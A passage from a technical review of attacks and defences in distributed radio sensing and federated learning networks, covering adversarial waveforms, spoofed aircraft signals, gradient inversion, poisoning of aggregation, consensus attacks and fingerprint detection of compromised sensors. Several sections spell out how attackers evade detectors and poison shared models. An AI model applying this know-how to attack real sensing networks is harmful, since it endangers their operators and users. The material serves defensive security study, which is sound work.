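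Real models do not fail independently. In tests by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, a universal waveform designed on one model and used against a different one succeeded between 49% and 90% of the time. Success stopped at 90% because a strong waveform made the model attribute every packet to the same one of the ten devices, which was correct for a tenth of the packets. Ma, Zhang and colleagues attribute the variation to how much the models' architectures differ, but their results only partly support this. When two convolutional networks differed by only two layers, waveforms designed on one fooled the other 52% and 57% of the time, and waveforms designed on recurrent networks, which are quite different, usually did better against both. An operator therefore cannot judge from a second model's design alone how much protection it gives.

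Capturing one node gives the attacker a copy of the shared model, which in Hussain and colleagues' prototype fits in a 30-kilobyte file. The attacker can then design waveforms and test them as often as needed without transmitting anything. In software tests by Gazit and colleagues, a waveform designed on the actual detector cut its score for the target drone from at least 0.90 to between 0 and 0.08. Waveforms not designed on that detector left the score between 0.33 and 0.64.

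The attacker can also use the captured node to measure how the attacker's own transmissions arrive there, which reveals the channel to that node but not the channels to the others. In Hussain and colleagues' scheme, the captured node also would not reveal keys that only other base stations hold. An operator who has to put the same model on every node can therefore still keep secrets that differ from node to node.

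### Learning the fusion rule from its decisions

Even without a copy of the model, an attacker can learn from how the network reacts. In spectrum sharing, the reaction is easy to see because the other users leave the channel when the fusion centre declares it busy. Suppose an attacker has narrowed the strength an imitation signal needs to trigger this reaction to a range of 32 dB. It transmits at the middle of the range, checks whether the other users leave, and discards half the range. After five such trials, it knows the threshold to within 1 dB, although noise would force it to repeat each trial several times.

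A learned fusion rule may have no single threshold, but the attacker can extend the same approach:

1. It varies its signal, or the reports of any nodes it controls, and records the network's decision each time.
2. It trains a substitute model to predict those decisions.
3. It searches the substitute for the smallest change that should produce the decision it wants.
4. It tries the change on the real network and adds the result to its data.

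Luo, Zhao and colleagues applied learned attacks to cooperative spectrum sensing in *When Attackers Meet AI* (2020), which Kim and colleagues cite among attacks on sensing data. *SATversary* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on a related task with eight SDRs, in which the attacker learned to pass as an authorised transmitter using only the classifier's acceptance or rejection of each message as feedback.

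Learning the rule is especially useful to an attacker who also controls a node. In the five-node network, a single false report changes the majority only if the other four are evenly split, which happens in about 15% of transmissions when each node detects with probability 0.8. An attacker who watches the network over time can learn to predict these splits, and so gains part of an omniscient attacker's advantage.

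The attack fails if the attacker cannot see the network's decisions. A surveillance network has an advantage because it does not have to reveal what it has detected. It loses that advantage if it sends each decision back to all its nodes, or if a patrol turns up every time it raises an alarm.

### Checking where a signal came from

However well a signal fools the classifiers, it still comes from a particular place, and nodes far apart can test whether that place is plausible. If a transmitter at position p sends a message at time t₀, node i at position rᵢ receives it at

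tᵢ = t₀ + ‖p − rᵢ‖/c,

where c is the speed of light. The attacker can choose t₀, but it drops out when the fusion centre subtracts one node's arrival time from another's. The difference depends only on where the transmitter is. Light travels 300 m in a microsecond, so a path difference of 30 km changes the arrival time by 100 microseconds.

Suppose receivers A and B are 60 km apart, and an aircraft claims to be 10 km above A. Its signal should reach A about 169 microseconds before it reaches B. If an attacker next to B sends the false message, B receives it about 200 microseconds before A does. The fusion centre can detect this mismatch even if the receivers' clocks are fairly poor, but not if they are off by a few milliseconds, since a radio signal travels about 300 km in a millisecond. Clocks set by GPS can be much more accurate, though an attacker could disturb them by spoofing GPS near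 the receivers.

Two receivers are not enough to rule out every other position. In the example, an attacker on the ground 4.6 km from A, in the direction of B, would produce the expected difference. A third receiver would rule that spot out, but another spot on the ground could still fit both differences. Four well-placed receivers generally leave no such spot. A false aircraft also has to move, so even against fewer receivers the attacker would have to keep moving to match it.

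The number of receivers this takes depends on the aircraft's altitude. Over flat ground, two antennas at heights a and b in metres can receive each other's signals up to about 4.1(√a + √b) km apart. For a receiver 10 m above the ground, that is about 425 km for an aircraft at 10,000 m but only 84 km for one at 300 m. If receivers are scattered at random, an average of ten in range gives a 99% chance of at least four. Reaching that average takes one receiver per 57,000 km² for aircraft at 10,000 m, but one per 2,200 km² for aircraft at 300 m. Hills, missed messages and receivers without accurate clocks increase the number needed.

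A simpler test, which does not need precise clocks, is to check which receivers heard the message. An attacker with an antenna 10 m above the ground can reach receivers at a similar height only within about 26 km, while a real airliner can reach them from hundreds of kilometres away. If ten distant receivers should have heard a message and each misses half of all messages, the chance that all ten miss a genuine one is 0.1%. With three receivers the chance is 12.5%, so their silence alone is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if they miss repeated messages, unless they are silent for a shared reason such as a network failure.

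These calculations describe favourable conditions and, as noted earlier, researchers have mostly tested location checks on simulated attacks.

Arrival times can also expose an aircraft that broadcasts a false position because someone has spoofed its GPS. The message still comes from the aircraft's true location, and with enough receivers the fusion centre can calculate that location. Location checks cannot detect a false identity, however. The military drone that used other aircraft's codes over the South China Sea would pass all these tests as long as it broadcast its true position.

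An attacker could aim a separate directional transmitter at each receiver and delay each copy of the message by the right amount. Each receiver would have to pick up only its own copy, which gets harder with every receiver the operator adds, especially if the attacker does not know where they all are. Compromised nodes offer an easier way because they can report false arrival times.

The same kind of check can expose a transmitter imitating a licence holder. If a television mast is 50 km away, nodes 2 km apart should receive it at strengths within about 0.3 dB of each other in open country. An imitator 100 m from one node and 2 km from another produces a difference of 26 dB, far more than buildings and terrain would usually cause.

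The fusion centre needs more than one bit from each node to make any of these checks. Signal strengths and the arrival times of separate messages take only a few bytes. A continuous signal has no obvious starting point, so the fusion centre would have to line up the nodes' recordings. A tenth of a second at a million samples a second is about 400 kilobytes per node, and a battery-powered network could probably send that much only for signals that already looked suspicious.

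## What changes when no one sees every node's report?

Krum, the median and the scores that a fusion centre keeps on its nodes all work by comparing one node's report with another's. Some designs deliberately give up that comparison. Random masks can hide the updates from the server, simultaneous transmissions can merge them in the air, or the nodes can average among themselves without a server. Hiding the reports protects the nodes' owners, and merging them saves radio time, but both also make a compromised node harder to detect.

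### What an update reveals about the data

A node calculates its update from its recordings, and someone who reads the update can sometimes recover those recordings. Suppose a unit in the first layer of a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then passes on the result only if it is positive. If only one example x activates the unit, the gradient is c·x for the weights and c for the bias, where c measures how strongly the unit affects the loss. Dividing the first by the second gives x exactly. If several examples activate the unit, the division gives only their weighted average, Σcᵢxᵢ/Σcᵢ.

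Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) show in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* how a server can recover individual examples from such averages. Suppose that only x₁ activates unit A, whose two gradients are 1.5 and 0.5. The server divides the first by the second and gets x₁ = 3. Both x₁ and x₂ activate unit B, whose gradients are 2.6 and 0.6, and their ratio of about 4.3 matches neither example. But the server has the model, so once it knows x₁ and its label, it can calculate that x₁ contributed 0.6 and 0.2. Subtracting these leaves 2.0 and 0.4, so x₂ = 5. Each recovered example may expose others in the same way.

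A server that only watched one round of honest training recovered 94–100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128. Earlier single-round attacks had recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the server tampered with the model. The attack needs a fully connected first layer, although Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi expect it to extend to some other networks. It also needs an update from a single training step, whereas nodes in federated averaging usually take many steps before reporting.

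Other attacks search for the data instead of solving for them. The server guesses the data, calculates the update that the guess would produce, and adjusts the guess until that update matches the one the node sent. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, conclude that such a search is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern systems, even when a node trains on one image at a time. They exclude attacks that solve for the data because these typically need a server that modifies the model. Their conclusion therefore doesn't conflict with Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack, which solves for the data without modifying the model. Neither study tested radio recordings.

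The mere possibility of such leaks can stop a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmissions after heart failure. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the model's weights might expose patients' data, and the pilot went no further.

### What updates and reports reveal about a node's position

Position leaks easily when it is one of the model's inputs. In *Location Leakage in Federated Signal Maps*, Bakopoulou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used real phone measurements to simulate phones that jointly learn to predict mobile signal strength from latitude and longitude. The server searches for the position whose gradient points in the same direction as the phone's, which gives an estimate near the average of the positions in the batch. In one example covering a week of one person's movements, the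 estimate was within 20 m of that average. With hourly batches, the estimates clustered around the person's home and workplace.

Averaging protects the location of a phone that moves around, but not that of a fixed sensor. For networks with a fully connected first layer, Bakopoulou and colleagues prove that the server recovers a weighted average of the positions in the batch. If every measurement comes from the same rooftop, that average is the rooftop's position. Two of their defences mislead the server by choosing training batches from widely spread places, so a node that never moves cannot use them.

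A model's parameters can also reveal users' positions. *Geometry-Aligned Differential Privacy for Location-Safe Federated Radio Map Construction* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated users who jointly map how buildings block radio signals. The model has one parameter for the height of the obstacle in each grid square, and a user's data tend to change the parameters of nearby squares most. An attacker can therefore estimate the user's position by averaging the squares' coordinates, weighted by the size of each change. This located users to within 7–9 m at the start of training and 22–24 m on average.

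Tian and colleagues propose that each user add random noise to the update, with more noise on some squares than others. This raised the attacker's error to more than 180 m, and the map was only about 0.2 dB less accurate than with evenly spread noise. But the noise also makes honest updates differ more from one another, which makes small malicious shifts like those of Baruch and colleagues harder to detect.

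Reports during operation can leak positions too. The survey *Location Privacy in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2018) explains that a fusion centre can infer a node's location from a few signal-strength reports on different channels. Each report on a known transmitter gives the node's rough distance from it. In open country the strength falls by 6 dB when the distance doubles, so an error of 3 dB could make a true distance of 10 km look like 7 or 14 km. Reports on several transmitters narrow down the node's location.

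The operator of covert listening posts already knows their positions, so the danger is that someone else learns them from the reports, such as an intruder at the fusion centre or a coalition partner entitled to the results but not the positions. Hiding the reports from the centre helps against both, but not against an adversary with a direction finder, because, as the survey also notes, a node's radio transmissions to the centre reveal its position. A hidden post therefore needs a cable or very short, infrequent transmissions.

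### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation lets a server calculate the sum of the nodes' updates without learning any individual update. Each pair of nodes agrees on a secret random number, which one node adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three nodes have updates of 4, 7 and 10. Nodes 1 and 2 share the number 50, nodes 1 and 3 share −20, and nodes 2 and 3 share 35.

| Node | True update | Masks | Server receives |
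|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +50 − 20 | 34 |
| 2 | 7 | −50 + 35 | −8 |
| 3 | 10 | +20 − 35 | −5 |
| Sum | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The server divides 21 by three and gets the correct mean of 7. Real systems do this for every parameter and use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so a masked value on its own carries no information about the update.

If node 3 loses its connection before it reports, the server receives 34 − 8 = 26 instead of 4 + 7 = 11, because two masks no longer cancel. Nodes give each other pieces of their secrets beforehand so the remaining nodes can help the server remove the leftover masks. This requires extra messages, and battery-powered sensors with poor links will need them often.

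Now suppose that node 3 is compromised and submits −1,000. The server receives 34, −8 and −1,015, which all look like random numbers, and the mean becomes −330. The server can tell that something is wrong, but not which node is responsible. It can only discard the whole round, and the attacker can do the same thing in the next one. If node 3 submits −5 instead, the mean is 2, which may not look suspicious. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) states that secure aggregation protects confidentiality but cannot stop a node from submitting an adversarial update. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need the individual values, so the server can only use the plain mean.

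Masks may also protect the recordings less than they seem to. If ten nodes each take one training step on 12 examples, the sum of their gradients is the gradient of a single batch of 120. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's passive attack recovered batches at least that large. The masks would still hide which node made each recording, and that matters most to a covert post.

Masked sums suit voting better than training. A k-out-of-n rule uses only the number of 1s, so a fusion centre that receives the masked total can apply the rule as before. But a compromised node can submit a 3 instead of a 1, which is enough to raise the alarm on its own in a five-node majority vote. Each node therefore has to prove that its hidden number is a 0 or a 1. This proof limits the attacker to one vote per compromised node, and the blinding share is the same as without masks. However, the fusion centre can no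 longer weight reliable nodes more heavily or notice a node that is always in the minority.

### Proofs about hidden updates

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about a hidden number is true and reveals nothing else about the number. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) explains how one system, RoFL, uses such proofs to limit the size of each update:

1. Each node sends a commitment, which is a number that fixes its update without revealing it.
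2. The node attaches a proof that the committed update is no larger than an agreed bound.
3. The server checks every proof. It can also combine the commitments into a commitment to the sum, and so check that the masked total comes from the updates that the nodes committed to.

The length of a proof grows with the logarithm of the number of model parameters, but the time to make and check it grows in proportion to that number. A proof for a million-parameter model would be only about 40% longer than one for the 16,000-parameter spectrum-sensing model, but would take about 60 times as long to make. Small models are therefore an advantage for sensors that use this protection.

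A bound on each node's update helps more in a larger network. If every update must be between −15 and 15, node 3 can still report −15 instead of 10 and pull the mean of the three nodes from 7 to −1.3. Among 100 nodes, the same false report moves the mean by only 0.25. A bound stops one node from replacing the model outright, but the small coordinated shifts that defeat Krum would normally fall within it because they are similar in size to honest updates.

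Nodes can prove more than this, such as that they carried out a training step correctly. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking* notes that practical systems keep to lightweight statements to limit the nodes' computing load. Even a proof of correct training would not show that the labels were right or that the antenna received a genuine signal.

In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the fusion centre publishes a proof that it filtered and combined the nodes' updates correctly. The centre measures how well the updates' directions agree, excludes those that score below a threshold and takes a weighted average of the rest. The proof reveals neither the updates nor how many were rejected. The filtering rule uses operations that take little computation to prove, and in the paper's tests accuracy did not collapse under several poisoning attacks. This is useful where partners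 suspect the centre of favouring its own nodes, and it partly answers Rosas and colleagues' objection to trusting the fusion centre. However, the centre can still see the updates, which are kept secret only from the public.

### Sums over small groups

A server can also receive the sums of several small groups instead of one large sum. For example, nine nodes can be arranged in a three-by-three grid, with the server receiving the sum of each row and each column. If one node is compromised, one row and one column look wrong, and the node is where they cross. The server still cannot compute any individual update, because six sums do not determine nine unknown values. If two nodes in different rows and columns are compromised, four nodes look suspect, including two honest ones.

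*FedGT* (2023) develops this idea, which comes from group testing in medicine, where a laboratory pools samples to save tests. Its server uses overlapping groups to identify malicious nodes and then trains on the rest. In experiments with poisoned image data, this kept the model accurate and did much better than an earlier private method based on the geometric median. Groups of one node give ordinary federated learning and a single group of all nodes gives secure aggregation, so the operator chooses a point between the two. The operator must also choose the overlaps carefully, because a server that learns the summed updates of nodes 1 and 2, of 2 and 3, and of 1 and 3 can solve for all three updates.

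The server needs a way to recognise a bad group, such as testing the group's model on trusted recordings. Without trusted data, it can use bucketing and take the median of the group means. The median fails once half the groups contain a compromised node, which takes far fewer compromised nodes when the groups are larger. The table gives the chance that a group contains at least one compromised node, if each node is compromised independently.

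| Compromised share α | Groups of 3 | Groups of 5 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |

A network that expects a tenth of its nodes to be compromised can therefore hide each node among about four others, but not among nine, so a listening post gets only modest privacy.

### Updates that add up in the air

Radio waves that arrive at an antenna together add up. Over-the-air aggregation uses this to calculate the sum during transmission. All nodes send at the same moment on the same frequency, with the signal's amplitude proportional to the value. The server receives

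y = Σ hᵢbᵢxᵢ + w,

where xᵢ is the value from node i, bᵢ is how strongly the node transmits it, hᵢ is its channel to the server and w is noise. Each honest node compensates for its own channel by choosing bᵢ = a/hᵢ, with the same a for everyone. The server then receives aΣxᵢ + w and divides by a times the number of nodes. Twenty nodes need as much airtime as one, and the server never receives an individual update.

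A compromised node can ignore the agreed power. The node with the weakest channel has to transmit at full power to be heard, and this limits a for the whole network. A node whose channel is 20 dB stronger should use a hundredth of its available power. If it transmits at full power instead, its amplitude is ten times what it should be, so it counts as ten nodes. If it also reverses its update while 19 honest nodes send similar ones, the mean shrinks to (19 − 10)/20 = 0.45 of its proper length. With a 26 dB advantage, it counts as 20 nodes and training goes backwards. In open country, a node 100 m from the server's antenna has this 26 dB advantage over one 2 km away. The nearest node is therefore a good first target for an attacker, and a stronger amplifier would add to its influence.

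The attacker may not need to capture a node. The server receives no separate messages that could carry a signature or a proof, so any transmitter on the right frequency can add to the sum the server receives. An outsider has to match the timing and phase of the other signals to steer the model, but can ruin it just by sending noise.

Several countermeasures are available, each with a cost:

- The server can reject a transmission that is stronger than honest nodes could produce. This catches crude attacks, but a reversed update cancels honest signals and can make the total weaker.
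- The operator can exclude the nodes with the weakest channels. If the remaining channels differ by at most 10 dB, a node with ordinary equipment counts as at most three. The excluded nodes are the distant ones, which may hear transmitters that nobody else can.
- Small groups can transmit in separate time slots, and the server takes the median of the group means. Twenty nodes in five groups use five slots instead of one, and the median withstands any two compromised nodes.
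- Each node can send only the sign of each parameter, as a tone on one of two frequencies, and the server picks the frequency with more energy. This removes the false numbers but makes power more important. Energy grows with the square of amplitude, so if the signals arrive with random phases, the node with a 20 dB advantage counts as 100 votes instead of ten.

The operator of a 20-node surveillance network should probably keep separate transmissions, since they add little overhead. Over-the-air aggregation makes more sense for thousands of devices, because transmitting one at a time would take too long and a single device close to the antenna makes up a smaller part of the total.

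### Averaging between neighbours

Engineers call the averaging in networks without a fusion centre consensus. Node i starts from its own measurement xᵢ(0) and updates its value in each round:

xᵢ(k + 1) = xᵢ(k) + ε Σ [xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)], summed over the neighbours j of node i.

The step ε must be smaller than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any node has. Suppose three nodes in a line start at 0, 3 and 9, with ε = 0.25. After one round they hold 0.75, 3.75 and 7.5. The sum is still 12, because whatever one node gains over a link, the other loses. Because the network is connected, all three converge to the mean of 4 over repeated rounds.

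Kallas studies an attacker who falsifies some nodes' measurements but leaves their software alone. Honest measurements are normally distributed around −μ when nobody is transmitting and +μ when somebody is, and each node reports a transmitter if the final average is above zero. In one example, nobody is transmitting, the true mean is −2.5, and the attacker makes two of the 20 nodes read 27. The 18 honest readings add up to about −45 and the two false ones to 54, so the average is 9/20 = +0.45 and every node reports a transmitter. Adding 27 to the two true readings instead would raise the average by 2 × 27/20 = 2.7, to +0.2, with the same result.

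In general, the false readings must exceed μ(1 − α)/α, which is 22.5 here. An attacker who can report any number can therefore blind the network with a single node, whereas one who can only flip bits needs half the nodes.

In a consensus network, the evidence of a false reading disappears almost at once. Suppose a node falsely reads 27, it has four neighbours at −2.5 whose other neighbours also hold −2.5, and ε = 0.2. The false node moves to 27 − 0.2 × 4 × 29.5 = 3.4, and each neighbour moves to −2.5 + 0.2 × 29.5 = 3.4. After one round, all five nodes hold the same value, so their values no longer show where the error came from.

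### Discarding extreme readings at the start

Kallas's defence therefore acts before the first exchange. Each node discards its own reading if the absolute value is above a threshold η. A node that does so takes no part in the averaging and only listens for the result. With η = 17.5 in the example above, the attacker has to keep its false readings below 17.5, which is too low to overcome the other 18 nodes, and the error rate drops to nearly zero.

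The attacker wants to stay just below the threshold, and the defender wants to set the threshold just below the attack, so Kallas treats the choice as a game in which neither knows the other's number. A very low threshold also harms the defender because it removes the honest readings that point most strongly to the right answer. If every node discards its reading, the network has to guess. At the equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The defender usually tries to set the threshold below the attack, but sometimes sets it high enough to keep almost every honest reading.

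| Nodes | Chance that a reading is false | Network's error at the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 20% | 11.0% |
| 50 | 20% | 5.6% |

The rows for 20 nodes use μ = 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Without an attack, such a network would make about four errors per million decisions. Without the defence, an attacker could make every decision wrong with a single false reading, if it were large enough. The defence therefore removes most, but not all, of the damage. The thesis gives μ as both 1 and 2 for the network of 50 nodes, so that row may not be comparable with the others.

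The defence assumes that the attacker controls only the signal, because a hijacked node would not discard its own false reading. It also assumes that the network stays connected when some nodes drop out. Kallas names several layouts in which the network is likely to stay connected, such as those where every node is linked to every other or where there are many random links, and leaves others for later work. If the network splits, each part computes its own average and the parts may reach opposite decisions.

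An attacker could provoke this. Suppose nodes in two valleys communicate only through a node on the ridge between them. If an attacker sends the ridge node an implausibly strong signal, it discards its reading and stops taking part, which cuts the network in two. A designer can prevent this by letting such nodes keep relaying, so that no link is lost. Every node would then run two averages. One is of the readings, with 0 for each discarded reading, and the other is of a counter that is 1 for a kept reading and 0 for a discarded one. Dividing the first average by the second gives the mean of the kept readings.

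### Trimming what the neighbours send

A hijacked node can send a false value in every round. The simplest attack is to send 27 every time. Every honest node keeps moving its value towards its neighbours' values, so in a connected network they all eventually reach 27, however many there are.

The usual protection is a trimmed mean that each node calculates for itself. Every node assumes that at most F of its neighbours are compromised, and in each round it does the following:

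1. It sorts the values that it received from its neighbours.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. Of the values below its own, it discards the F smallest in the same way.
4. It averages what is left with its own value.

A false value can survive this filtering only if it is not extreme. If a false value higher than the node's own remains after the node discards the F largest, at least one of the discarded values came from an honest neighbour and was at least as high. Honest nodes' values therefore always stay within the range of the honest starting values.

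This guarantee does not ensure that a network makes the correct yes-or-no decision. In Kallas's setting with μ = 1, about three of 18 honest readings are above zero even when nobody is transmitting. A final value above zero can therefore be within the honest range, so trimming alone does not rule out a false alarm. Better sensors reduce this risk. With μ = 2.5, the chance that any of the 18 honest readings is on the wrong side of zero is only about 11%.

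Trimming also needs many more links than plain averaging. Suppose there are two clusters of ten nodes, one starting at 0 and the other at 10, and every node can hear its whole cluster and exactly one node in the other. With F = 1, every node discards its single message from the other cluster as an outlier, so the two clusters never agree, even with no attacker. Plain averaging would bring all 20 nodes to 5.

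Agreement is guaranteed if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside that group, where F is the number of compromised neighbours each node must tolerate. Network theorists call such a network (2F + 1)-robust. To meet this condition, every node needs at least three neighbours to tolerate one compromised neighbour, and five to tolerate two. If nodes are scattered at random with an average of ten neighbours each, about 3% will have fewer than five. Even where all 20 nodes hear each other, the condition guarantees agreement with only four compromised nodes, though trimming may withstand more in practice. Radio range and terrain determine how many neighbours a node has, so an operator may have to add relays in the places that are hardest to guard.

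Open radio broadcasts make it harder for a compromised node to tell each neighbour something different, as the traitorous general can, because all the neighbours receive the same value. To send different values, the node needs a directional antenna or separately addressed messages, and neighbours can detect the contradiction by comparing what they received.

### Training without a server

Nodes can train a model the same way they average measurements. Each node takes a training step on its own data, then moves its parameters towards those of its neighbours. The privacy problem remains without a server, because a node's neighbours all see its updates, and a captured node can try to reconstruct its neighbours' recordings from the updates it receives.

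A stubborn node is dangerous here too, although the honest nodes' data now pull the other way. Take a single parameter W that honest training reduces by ηW in each round, so its correct value is 0. One compromised node has a link to one of h honest nodes and always sends the value B. If the honest nodes stay close to one another, the two forces balance when hηW = ε(B − W), which gives

W = εB/(ε + hη).

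With a learning rate of η = 0.001, ε = 0.1 and 100 honest nodes, W settles at half of whatever the attacker sends. Honest nodes mix their models much faster than they learn from data, so a single link can outweigh a great deal of honest training. Zhang and Zhu saw false results spread this way between support vector machines.

Each node could trim its neighbours' parameters, but it has far fewer values to compare than a server does. With α = 10% and six neighbours per node, about 11% of honest nodes have two or more compromised neighbours, so trimming with F = 1 fails for them. Raising F to 2 reduces the failure rate to 1.6%, but each node then discards up to four of its six neighbours' values for every parameter. If a server received all the updates, only 10% of them would come from compromised nodes, which is well within what the median can tolerate.

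A node can instead clip its neighbours' influence by treating any model further away than a distance τ as if it were exactly τ away in the same direction. In the example, the attacker's pull is then at most ετ per round, so W settles no higher than ετ/(hη), which equals τ for these numbers, however large B is. A smaller τ therefore limits the attacker more, but it also slows the spread of anything that only one honest node has learned, such as the signal of a transmitter in its own valley.

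## How can an operator find and remove compromised nodes?

An operator cannot rely on comparing nodes' reports if the attacker may control most of the nodes, and cannot compare them at all under secure aggregation, which hides individual reports. In either case, the operator needs other evidence. It can monitor how a node's processor and memory behave, check which software the node runs, or transmit a known signal and see whether the node reports it. Each of these checks misses some attacks and raises false alarms. When few nodes are compromised, false alarms can outnumber true ones, so the operator needs a response that does little harm to an honest node.

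### Behavioural fingerprinting

A spectrum sensor in the Electrosense network repeats the same scan about every 50 seconds, moving from 20 MHz to 1.6 GHz in small steps and sending its readings to the server. A sensing program that has been changed to falsify readings does extra work, such as saving old readings to a file or requesting random numbers. The operating system can count such events, and the counts for one scan form a behavioural fingerprint.

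Huertas Celdrán, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues (2022), in *CyberSpec*, built a detector on this idea:

1. During each 50-second scan, a small program on the node counts events in memory, files, the network connection and other parts of the system.
2. The node runs normally for eight days, and a server trains a model on the counts from that period alone.
3. From then on, the server measures how far each new set of counts departs from normal and raises an alert if the departure exceeds a threshold.

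The model may be an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the input from them. An autoencoder trained only on normal counts reconstructs normal counts well and abnormal ones badly. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues compress 68 counts into 32 numbers and set the error threshold at the average error on normal data plus three standard deviations.

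The operator doesn't need examples of attacks, but must be sure that nobody compromised the node during the training days. Monitoring uses 0.5–2% of one processor core, with peaks of 8%, and produces a result within a minute of the start of a scan.

### Which falsifications the detector caught

Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues monitored 75 kinds of event on four Electrosense sensors (one Raspberry Pi 3 and three Raspberry Pi 4s). They ran two versions of the normal software for five days each, then eight kinds of report falsification for four hours each. The table gives the share of 50-second windows that their autoencoder flagged during each attack, as a range across the four sensors.

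| Attack | What the node reports for the affected bands | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Its true readings plus random noise | 100% |
| Hop | Its true readings with random noise in random places | 100% |
| Mimic | A fresh copy of another band's readings | 100% |
| Spoof | A copy of another band's readings plus random noise | 100% |
| Confusion | The readings of different bands, swapped | 100% |
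| Delay | Old readings, held back for a fixed time | 100% |
| Freeze | The same old readings of each band in every scan | 0–4% |
| Repeat | One stored set of readings in every affected band | 3–6% |

The detector wrongly flagged 0–4% of normal windows. It classified the older version of the sensing software as normal even though that version was not in its training data, so the operator may not have to retrain it from scratch after a routine update.

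Huertas Celdrán and colleagues tested seven attacks on nine sensors and varied how much spectrum each attack altered. A single model for all nine sensors flagged at most 32% of freeze windows and 29% of repeat windows. Both attacks store readings once and then only read them back, and the researchers explain that the model mostly missed them because their monitor did not count file reads. The model caught the other five attacks almost every time, but it flagged only 61% of windows when the noise attack covered just 20 kHz.

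Failing to detect the freeze attack is a serious gap for surveillance, because any transmission that begins after the node has stored its readings never appears in its reports. An attacker can use this to hide a transmitter. A fusion centre can catch a crude freeze attack without a fingerprint, because frozen readings are identical from scan to scan, while noise makes genuine readings vary.

The detector also raises false alarms on nodes that weren't in its training data. When Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues trained it only on Raspberry Pi 4s, it flagged every normal window from the Raspberry Pi 3. Even among nodes of the same model, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues got false alarms in 20–30% of normal windows from nodes left out of training. A few nodes caused most of these alarms, and the researchers suggest that network traffic or device temperature may be the reason.

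### Attacks that leave fewer traces

The results depend heavily on how the attacker writes the program. In his bachelor's thesis, *Implementation and Detection of Spectrum Sensing Data Falsification Attacks Affecting Crowdsensing Platforms*, Wassink (2022) rewrote the seven attacks so that the program keeps stolen readings in variables instead of writing them to files. He then recorded system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) on a Raspberry Pi 3. The best detector caught just under half of the attack samples, and only when the attack altered 800 MHz of spectrum.

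Noise and spoof were the exceptions. They each opened a file more than 500 times in one minute, compared with six times for the normal program, because they fetched each random number from a file. Wassink recognised this as an oversight. An attacker could probably avoid the extra file openings by generating the random numbers inside the program.

Wassink's numbers are not directly comparable with those of the earlier studies because he used a different kind of fingerprint. But in earlier work on the same model of device, system calls had clearly separated the file-based attacks from normal behaviour, so the rewriting probably explains much of the drop. The fingerprint detects side effects of falsification, and a competent programmer can remove many of them. An attacker with administrator rights could also leave the monitoring program running and replace its counts with a recording of a normal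 day.

Monitoring from outside the node avoids that last problem. *An AI-Based Solution for Secure Service Provisioning in IoT* (2026) builds fingerprints from network traffic, including the ports and protocols a device uses and the time between its packets. These fingerprints can expose malware that contacts its controller, but they are much less likely to expose a false report, which has the usual destination, timing and size.

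### When nodes poison the detector

The autoencoder in the table came from federated learning. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues used 12 participants, four for each of three device types, and the shared detector was about as accurate as one trained on pooled data. They then turned some participants against it in three ways:

- **False data.** A compromised node trains on recordings of an attack as if they were normal, so that the detector learns to ignore that attack.
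- **Model cancelling.** Each of f attackers among K participants sends the current model multiplied by a factor a, chosen so that K − f + af = 0. If six of 18 participants attack, a = −2, and the 12 honest models cancel against the six false ones.
- **Random parameters.** The node sends random numbers in place of a model.

When one of the 12 nodes trained on false data, the detector's F1 score fell below 70% with the plain mean. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are true. Four such nodes made the detector useless. The median did best under all three attacks and was almost unaffected by model cancelling, even with six attackers among 18 nodes. False data from one of the Raspberry Pi 4s still noticeably worsened its results.

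Results were worse for a second detector, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both normal operation and attacks. Flipped labels did little harm under the plain mean and least under the trimmed mean. The median did badly, especially on the Raspberry Pi 3 devices. These were a minority with different normal behaviour, so the median tended to discard what their models had learned. No aggregation rule gave adequate protection against model cancelling.

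The nodes also sent their own alarm thresholds, which gave the attacker another target. The server discarded thresholds far from the average and used the highest of the rest. If attackers sent values between a million and a billion and even one passed this filter, the detector would never raise an alarm. Two very different false values can be enough, because the larger one inflates the standard deviation and so keeps the smaller one from being discarded.

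An operator can avoid forged models and thresholds by training the detector centrally. Each node would send the server 75 counts every 50 seconds, or about half a megabyte per day, and no radio recordings. Compromised nodes could still send false counts, but the server could at least inspect them.

### Other checks compared

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
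| Behavioural fingerprinting | Falsifying software that changes the node's workload | Carefully written attacks, forged counts, spoofed signals | About ten days of clean recordings per node, frequent false alarms |
| Remote attestation | Changed software, however it behaves | Flaws in approved software, false signals, malware that leaves before the check | Protected key storage on every node, a list of approved versions |
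| Known reference transmissions | Nodes that misreport the test signal, including faulty ones | Nodes that recognise the test or lie only about one target | Transmitters, airtime, a licence |
| Limits on enrolment | Fake nodes that arrive in large numbers | Hijacked nodes and patient attackers | Slower growth, fewer volunteers |
| Mixed hardware and software | Nothing by itself, but limits how many nodes one flaw opens | Flaws in shared components | More versions to maintain and more fingerprints to train |
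| Protected reference nodes | False reports near a guarded node, even from a majority | False reports where no guarded node can hear the signal | Secure sites and better equipment |

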